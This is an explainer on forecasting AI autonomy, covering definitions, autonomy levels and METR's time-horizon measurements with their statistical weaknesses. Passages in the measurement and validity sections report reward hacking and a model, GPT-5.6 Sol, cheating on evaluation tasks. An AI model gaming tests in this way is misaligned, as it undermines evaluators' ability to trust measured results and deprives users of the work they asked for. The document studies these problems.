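# Forecasting how fast AI systems gain autonomy, and whether the change comes gradually or abruptly

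## Deciding what to forecast: three meanings of AI autonomy

AI autonomy is the degree to which an AI system works without a person's help or supervision. Language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, at first did little more than answer questions that people typed. Developers have since connected them to web browsers, file systems and programming tools, and the resulting systems now finish work that would take a skilled person hours. Companies planning their staffing, governments writing rules and researchers studying AI safety all want to know how fast autonomy will increase. Their forecasts often differ because people mean different things by "autonomy". The word has at least three meanings, and a system can become much more autonomous in one sense without changing in another.

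### Agents and their parts

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal over many steps. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action, until it finishes or stops to ask for something. Definitions differ a little. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the term for the whole software system, which may contain several models.

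The scaffold is the software around the model. It runs the loop, supplies the tools and contains the rules about when to ask a person for approval, so two agents built on the same model can differ widely in autonomy. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring autonomy by reading this code, without running the agent.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and strengthening whatever behaviour scored well. It suits coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains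 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays this contrast from MIT Technology Review. Forecasters should therefore expect ability to grow unevenly across kinds of work.

### Ability, permission and use

*Autonomy in ability* is how long or difficult a task a system can finish without human help. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses the word this way, to mean the most complex class of tasks that an agent completes from start to finish with acceptable reliability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses it as a time horizon, the length of the tasks a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. *Autonomy granted* is what a system may do without a person's approval. *Autonomy exercised* is how much work a system actually does without a person stepping in.

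Suppose a company gives its programmers a coding agent. In tests, the agent can turn a written description of a new feature into working code, a job that would take a skilled engineer a full day. The company's settings let the agent edit files and run tests, but only an engineer may publish the result to customers. On an ordinary afternoon, an engineer using the agent corrects a misunderstanding after four minutes, answers a question from it three minutes later, and eventually does the last part herself. Three different descriptions of this agent's autonomy would all be accurate. Someone who has seen only the test results will credit it with a day of autonomy, the company's security officer will say it is free to do anything short of publishing, and someone reading the usage logs will see that it works alone for a few minutes at a time.

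Each of these quantities can change without the others. A new model may make the agent more capable under the same settings. An administrator can grant the right to publish without changing the model, and the engineer may come to trust the agent and watch it less closely. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requires users by default to approve each action, so some of any rise in its unsupervised work comes from people changing that setting. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice, and that models can handle more autonomy than this.

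Organisations already distinguish between what workers can do and what they may do. An employee may be able to sign a contract, for example, and still need a manager's approval. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil, with one five-step scale for capability and another for permission. Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which caps the permission it can receive. They then consider the possible damage, who would be accountable for it, and whether anyone could undo the action. Engineers can easily undo a coding agent's changes if they are saved in a version-control system, but commands sent to a chemical plant are harder to undo. Agents with the same ability can therefore receive very different permissions. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay on the three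 lower steps, where people still execute, instruct or supervise.

The cap is company policy, though, and a careless user can ignore it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may have broad permissions but perform poorly on long tasks. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a system's permissions always lag behind its abilities.

### Five levels by the user's role

People have graded automation in levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The levels of driving automation for cars are a later example. For AI agents, the framework adopts the scale of Feng and colleagues, who define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They base the levels on what the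 user still has to do.

To show that the level does not depend on ability, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and vary only the design. At every level, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

| Level and user's role | How the work goes | Control the user keeps | Example systems, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
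| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches, summarises reports on request and completes code | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work | The user can take over any part at any time | OpenAI Operator |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and consults the user on direction and sources | The user gives feedback and requests changes, but may be unable to take over | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
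| 4. Approver | The agent works alone and returns only for passwords, obstacles and consequential actions | The user approves or refuses, and can set in advance what needs approval | Devin, Manus |
| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Levels 3 and 4, where the user is a consultant and an approver respectively, are easy to confuse. A level 3 agent may ask the user what the report should look like, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. Level 4 saves the user effort on small decisions, but Feng and colleagues worry that a disengaged user will approve everything without reading it. They doubt that level 5 is worth its risks in most cases, because small errors compound when nobody can correct them. They allow exceptions for closed test environments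 and for material so complicated that a person intervening would make the result worse.

A scale like this can classify products or the permissions inside a company. Because it describes design, it fits autonomy granted best of the three meanings. The coding agent in the earlier example would be near level 4 by design, since it must stop only before publishing, but the engineer works with it much as a level 2 collaborator would.

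Feng and colleagues also sketch a test that takes an agent's ability into account. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a person gives it approvals in the next round, then advice, then more active help, until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. The result holds only for that set of tasks and that threshold, so the same agent can rate level 5 on easy tasks and level 2 on hard ones.

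These levels cannot measure how fast autonomy is growing, because they only rank systems. Level 4 involves the user less than level 2, but it is not twice as autonomous, and nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The levels also do not measure how difficult the work is. Two systems were already at the top level in June 2025, one of them an agent that plays Minecraft, so an agent that does a month of engineering could not be ranked above them. A developer can also move an agent up or down a level by changing its settings.

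Forecasters can get a rate from autonomy levels by counting the systems that reach them. For example, if a company recorded each quarter what share of its agents ran at level 4 or above, forecasters could measure how fast that share grew.

### Doubling time

Forecasters usually express the growth of autonomy in ability as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) says its original data showed the longest time horizon among leading models doubling around every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, which is a factor of about 3.3 a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives a factor of about 10 a year.

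The difference between these two doubling times is larger than it looks, because halving a doubling time squares the yearly growth factor. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the starting value by about 11 and the faster by about 100. To get from tasks of one working day (8 hours) to tasks of one working month (about 167 hours), the horizon must grow 21-fold, or about 4.4 doublings. That takes 31 months at the slower rate and 16 at the faster.

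Doubling makes sense only for a quantity with a real zero, such as hours or money. The ECI's zero is arbitrary, so analysts give its growth in points per year. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, objects more generally that no available measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. On that view, a doubling of the time horizon describes task length, and calling it a doubling of capability adds an assumption. The objection seems right, and a forecaster can address it by predicting the measured quantity itself.

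### What a usable forecast must state

The claim that "agents will soon work on their own" is too vague to be proved wrong. In one sense it came true before June 2025, and in another it will stay false until an agent can run a company. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about timelines for advanced AI, because people have different milestones in mind. A useful forecast has to specify the meaning of autonomy, the work, the success rate, the systems, the date, and the condition it depends on.

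The choice among ability, permission and use depends on who needs the answer. An economist studying jobs will care most about use, while a laboratory deciding on safeguards needs to know about ability. The kind of work matters as much. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, although models kept improving on tasks that a program can check. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in messy real work. A forecast about "software tasks on METR's suite" and one about "the work of a software engineer" could easily resolve in opposite directions.

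The success rate is usually 50% or 80%, and the difference matters a lot to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. If a project needs five tasks to succeed and each succeeds independently half the time, the whole project succeeds about 3% of the time. At 80% per task, it succeeds about a third of the time, which is still far too low for work that nobody checks.

Deciding which systems a forecast covers has become harder because AI companies use unreleased models internally. METR's latest evaluation, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, covers public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at public models could see one jump and otherwise steady progress, while the internal models make an acceleration visible. METR also warns in *Task-Completion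 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, that results for public models may come some time after release and that it may skip some releases entirely. A forecast with a deadline should therefore specify whether the deadline applies to a model's release or its measurement.

The obvious condition to attach to a forecast is that nobody deliberately slows development. A forecaster who expects rapid technical progress but also a fair chance of a government pause should publish the two judgements separately, because readers can't recover either one from a single combined date.

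Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, specified nearly everything on this list in January 2026, when she forecast the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of that year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that by March METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. All three of her figures lie inside that interval, so a forecasting question also needs to specify in advance which number counts. Otherwise, both sides can claim to have won.

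With these choices made, and ability as the kind of autonomy at issue, the vague claim becomes a question that a stranger could settle:

> Will METR publish, by 31 March 2028, an 80% time horizon of at least 167 hours on its current suite of software tasks for any AI model publicly available by 31 December 2027? The answer is based on METR's central estimate. If METR gives only a lower bound, a bound of 167 hours or more counts as yes. The question is void if METR stops publishing such estimates before the deadline, or if a law or an agreement among developers halts the training of more capable models for over three months before the end of 2027.

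## Measuring the longest task an AI can finish alone

METR calculates a model's time horizon in many steps, and changing one of them can move the result by half. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) developed the procedure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because ordinary benchmarks were a poor guide to progress over many years. Models were reaching the top of new benchmarks faster and faster, and scores on different benchmarks had no clear relation to each other. The researchers instead used the time skilled people take to complete tasks as the scale, which let them put GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of two seconds, on the same chart as the models of 2025.

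### Tasks and human times

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues added 66 tasks, each a single step of programming work lasting one to 30 seconds, so that even early models would be able to pass some.

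In one of the shortest tasks, the model must pick the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, using only examples to work out the rules, takes a person 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without losing any functions. Software scores every result. METR also wants each task to be one coherent piece of work that people could not easily divide among themselves, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

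To measure how long the tasks take, METR hired software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists with an average of about five years' experience. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of their attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, the specialists succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human timing.

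An hour on this scale is an hour of work for someone who has never seen the project. METR suggests thinking of a new hire or freelance contractor. People who know the code can be much faster. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers.

### Running the models

METR first connects the model to a scaffold and tries it on a small set of practice tasks. Staff use these tasks to choose a scaffold that suits the model and to fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run each task in the main suite several times, because a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR later settled on six. Each run has limits on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

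Afterwards, METR's staff look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Software flags suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR changes the scores where necessary. A whole evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks.

The next step requires a pass or fail for every run, but some tasks produce a continuous score, such as how much faster a program became. METR sets the pass mark for these tasks at human performance. On HCAST, this is the target the human testers were trying to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR also gives similar tasks less weight. Each task in a family of n has a weight of 1/√n, so 16 variants of one problem together count as much as four unrelated tasks.

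### From success rates to a horizon

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. In the original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. METR describes the decline for each model with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

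Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the h and b that best match the passes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is one half. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^(−b).

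Exam designers use similar curves to put people and questions on one scale, a technique called item response theory. They usually estimate a question's difficulty from how many people get it right. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it, so its results are in hours.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39/b doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

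Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of 27 minutes in METR's first results, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The longer task length is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.42 doublings. On a logistic curve, the log-odds of success fall by 1.39 between 80% and 50%, so each doubling lowers them by about 0.4, which cuts the odds of success by about a third. On this curve, the model would succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks.

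It also puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that estimate is not reliable. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks would distort the result. If one task in fifty has a faulty scorer that rejects correct work, even a perfect model can't score above 98%. The curve is also only approximate for short tasks. Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates between tasks shorter and longer than a minute, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis, found a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

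The slope for Opus 4.5 was unusually shallow. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.5 and 0.7. For Opus 4.5, the gap was nearly elevenfold. The model set a record at 50%, but The Decoder noted that its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as those of older models. Whether a forecaster saw progress therefore depended on which success rate they tracked.

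### What a horizon means

A 12-hour horizon measures how difficult the tasks are that an agent can do. People often take it to mean that the agent can work for 12 hours by itself, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A note by one of the method's main authors, published by METR (2026), describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" means that the steps have to follow one another.

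A model with a 50% average success rate may be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. METR cites GPT-5, an OpenAI model whose horizon on the original suite was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying after a failure would therefore help with some tasks but not others. A company that knew which tasks the model always solves could hand those over well before the average success rate looked acceptable.

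To see what had improved as horizons grew, Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, and o1 did so in 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Because o1 had solved more of the easy tasks, its failures were on harder ones, so the counts don't show that newer models are more inclined to give up. They do suggest that recovering from mistakes was a large part of the improvement.

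### How precise the numbers are

METR estimates the uncertainty by resampling. It draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the interval ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to just over 21 hours.

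Much of this error affects all models in the same direction. If the suite's tasks are unusually easy for their length, every model's measured horizon is longer. Kwa and colleagues therefore had more confidence in the growth rate than in the horizon of any particular model. They calculated the rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240.

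The next version of the suite made that a little less certain. For Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The estimated horizon of the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The two estimates use mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

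METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, which had a smaller but still visible effect. On the same tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. For o3 and GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, METR found that the difference in scores was too large to attribute to chance. It thinks the old scaffold worked slightly better for those two models. A horizon therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model, and another laboratory with a better scaffold might measure a longer one.

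The larger suite made the measurements of strong models more precise. For Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. But only five of those 31 had human timings, one fewer than before, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty in the curve fit that keeps estimates from becoming extreme when there is little data. In the table below, all the values from the original suite and the January release predate this correction. Most of the corrected values are rounded figures from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took them from METR's page about a month after the change.

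| Model and release date | Original suite, 170 tasks (uncorrected) | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks (uncorrected) | Time Horizon 1.1 after 3 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10.3 min) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9 min) | about 4 min |
| o3, April 2025 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | about 3 h |
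| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | – | – | about 12 h (5 to 66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), added May 2026 | – | – | at least 16 h |

*50% time horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets.*

GPT-5 has three different horizons in this table, although the model did not change. Anyone comparing an old forecast with a new measurement has to check that both use the same version of the suite, because otherwise part of the apparent progress may come from METR's revisions.

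### When the suite ran out of hard tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were too hard for the models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so, as Lee explains, METR could put a fairly good lower bound on the model's horizon but had trouble setting an upper bound. The upper end of the interval, 66 hours, is more than five times the central estimate.

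The 12-hour figure was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Many people took this as a sign that progress was accelerating. Lee thinks nobody can tell from these data whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, and METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee seems right about this one model, because the interval includes both six hours, which would mean no gain over GPT-5.2, and 48 hours.

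In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. With those tasks, METR could only establish a value of "at least 16 hours" for the model. If a forecaster plots it as exactly 16 hours and the true value is higher, the trend line will be too flat, and any slowdown it shows may only reflect the lack of harder tasks.

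### Costlier work, measured in money

One way around the shortage is to give people and models a problem that nobody completely finishes, and compare how much progress each makes for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it. The costs include labour, running the AI and computing power for experiments.

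In July 2026, METR estimated how much work went into improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. According to the interviews, most of that time went into ideas that failed.

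Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. At METR's rate for human work, $3,300 pays for about 21 hours of a contributor's time, which yields a gain of about 1.3%. People would gain about 4% with the full $10,000, so they were still clearly ahead of the models at that budget.

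METR stresses that its figure for the human cost is very uncertain, and the horizons depend directly on it. If people really needed $5,000 per 1%, the same results would make the models look much better. The speedrun was also already highly optimised when the models started. Still, the test can show whether a model keeps making progress as its budget grows, which a pass-or-fail score hides. In METR's earlier tests, agents often beat people at small, cheap problems but fell behind as the budgets and difficulty increased.

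In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks, including a constrained "budget" version of the earlier speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments. METR mainly wanted to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, which a time horizon on well-defined software tasks cannot show by itself. Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation, but it could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

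### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's evidence on how well public models do the kinds of work involved in AI research. The update's title describes these abilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR extended its suite with more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Progress still followed an exponential trend on tasks that software can check, but the models were weaker where the work required judgement.

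Newsroom America says that task lengths in METR's original plot doubled every four months. The 2025 paper gave a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR later calculated for models since 2023. Comparing the November results with the seven-month figure would make a pace that has been steady since 2023 look like a sudden acceleration.

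Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but timing people on them is much more expensive. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun, a single attempt at a one-month task (167 hours) would cost about $25,000. Nearly half the human attempts at the longer tasks in the original suite failed, so METR might have to pay for two attempts to get one usable time. METR could use estimated times instead, but if the estimates are consistently too high for the longest tasks, the strongest models will get horizons that are too long and the trend will look steeper than it is, an error that adding more tasks would not correct.

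METR also tested judgement directly. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of their work useful. Designing evaluations is a good test of research ability because it resembles the researchers' own work, which involves deciding what is worth measuring and anticipating how a test could mislead.

The models had nevertheless improved. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. A design can evidently pass METR's bar and still be of no practical use to the people who asked for it. The ratings show that the models improved but not how fast, because the steps between ratings have no fixed size. If the next models are rated "clearly above the bar", that could be a larger or smaller improvement than this one.

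In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This skill matters in research because a researcher choosing between two directions often has only arguments to go on until someone runs the deciding experiment. No program can quickly confirm that an argument is good, so we would expect models trained with reinforcement learning to be weak here. The weakness may not be permanent, and the evaluation designs did improve within a year.

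Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has written sceptically about claims for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz, who contributed to METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters can still ask questions about such work that don't rely on a doubling time. For example, they can ask the yes-or-no question of whether METR's staff will call an evaluation designed by a model useful before the end of 2027. As of November 2026, the staff had not done so.

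## Testing how far the task-length measure can be trusted

Errors in the time horizon distort a forecast most when they affect new models more than old ones. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the growth rate is unaffected, and even a tenfold error means a milestone arrives only 3.3 doublings later than forecast, or about 14 months at METR's 131-day doubling time. But if the newest models' horizons are overstated more than those of older models, the estimated growth rate is too high, and the forecast error grows with each year the forecast extends.

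### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exact, although it usually comes from only a few people. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for this uncertainty when calculating the horizons and doubling times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and the confidence intervals around the horizons widened by 14%.

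The horizons themselves are less certain, because skilled people differ a lot in how long they take to do the same task. If METR's testers as a group were slower or faster than skilled people in general by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at the recent rate.

Failed attempts are another source of error. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task takes them longer than that, but METR uses only successful attempts because its testers often failed for irrelevant reasons. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, horizons rose by 28–47%. METR also acknowledges that using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the average times by about 25%. Both choices make the published horizons shorter. On the other hand, METR accepts that top engineers, such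 as those at AI companies, would beat its testers' times, and using them would shorten the horizons.

Nathan Witkin (2026), in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the human times are unreliable enough to invalidate the whole benchmark. METR's staff recruited the testers mainly through their own professional networks, and he calculates that each task had only about three successful attempts. METR also paid by the hour, so testers could earn more by working slowly. But the bonuses Witkin describes weaken this last point. On a task that takes four hours on average, a tester paid $75 an hour would earn an extra $75 by taking an hour longer than necessary, compared with a $150 bonus for succeeding and another $300 for finishing fastest.

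Witkin is right that three acquaintances of METR's staff can't represent all software engineers. METR answers that consistency mattered more than the choice of testers, because it aimed to measure a trend. This argument holds if the testers' bias is about the same for short tasks as for long ones.

Errors in the task lengths may bias the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler suspects that more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the growth rate would come out too low. Most tasks of eight hours or more have estimated times rather than human timings, which could make the growth rate come out too high. METR argues that its tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that increases with length would hardly alter the long-run doubling time.

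Estimates of recent growth are more sensitive to errors in how long tasks are thought to take people. The horizon doubled twice in six months, from about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If METR's time estimates for the longest tasks were double the true values, and the horizon for Opus 4.6 was really 6 hours, it doubled only once in that period. The same error would add only about 15% to the doubling time calculated from GPT-4 in 2023 to Opus 4.6. Claims that progress has recently accelerated therefore require more accurate human times than claims based on the whole trend.

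### Unequal steps in difficulty

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AIs rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* drops this assumption and fits a flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs. Difficulty rises fairly steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for the AIs than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two steps are the same size on METR's chart.

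The researchers tested the curve by splitting METR's 79 families of tasks into five groups, fitting it to four and predicting the results in the fifth. The curve predicted better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. The curve moved some of these models' horizons outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the curve and the straight line gave nearly the same result.

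The flat stretch has little effect on the published trend because METR uses a model's results on every task to place it on the chart. The researchers also calculated a general ability score for each model, which doesn't depend on converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where it is wrong about which tasks a model completes half the time.

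The 228 tasks in this analysis stop at around 30 hours, so they can't show how much harder a one-week task is for an AI than a one-day task. This matters because METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America. If difficulty levels off again beyond 30 hours, the horizon could shoot up after a modest improvement in the models, while a steep rise in difficulty would make steady progress look like a stall.

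### Scarce tasks, leaked tasks and cheating

The shortage of long tasks, which gave Claude Opus 4.6 an interval of about 5 to 66 hours, also makes the central estimate fragile. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours, its value at the time, to 8 hours or 20.

This mostly affects individual models, and a trend through many of them is steadier. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, re-analysed the data with methods from educational testing and, assuming a constant growth rate, got a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). Two curves that allow growth to accelerate and one that levels off fitted the data about as well. The measurements can therefore support an estimate of the recent average rate, but they can't show whether that rate is about to change.

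A small suite is also easier to train for. When Claude Opus 4.5 set its record in late 2025, only 14 tasks in the suite were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for that year's leading models. METR had published the topics of these tasks, so a laboratory could have trained its models on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

Some tasks and solutions were also public, so models may have seen them in training. Witkin traced 35 of the families of longer programming tasks in the original suite. Eleven consisted of tasks with published solutions, and another ten consisted of tasks that were public without their solutions. If newer models have memorized more of this material, the estimated growth rate will be too high. Removing the public tasks from the original data gives a doubling time of roughly eight months, close to the published seven. This is some reassurance,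 but so few tasks remain that the error bars are very wide.

Cheating has produced the largest discrepancy so far. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a bigger gap than the human times could explain. The choice also changes the apparent rate of progress. A horizon of 11 hours would mean no improvement since Opus 4.6 four months earlier, while 270 hours would mean the horizon had doubled more than four times. The two higher figures are also far above 16 hours, the longest horizon METR trusted its tasks to measure at the time, so neither is a good estimate.

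The scoring rule should depend on the question. A company that wants to leave the model unsupervised should count cheating as failure, because cheating doesn't produce the work the company asked for. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried has reason to leave out the runs where it cheated, since it may also be able to do those tasks honestly. A forecasting question therefore has to name its scoring rule in advance.

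### From half the time to nearly always

Most uses of an unsupervised agent need a success rate well above 50%. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from one success rate to another. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, however long the task is. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

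P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

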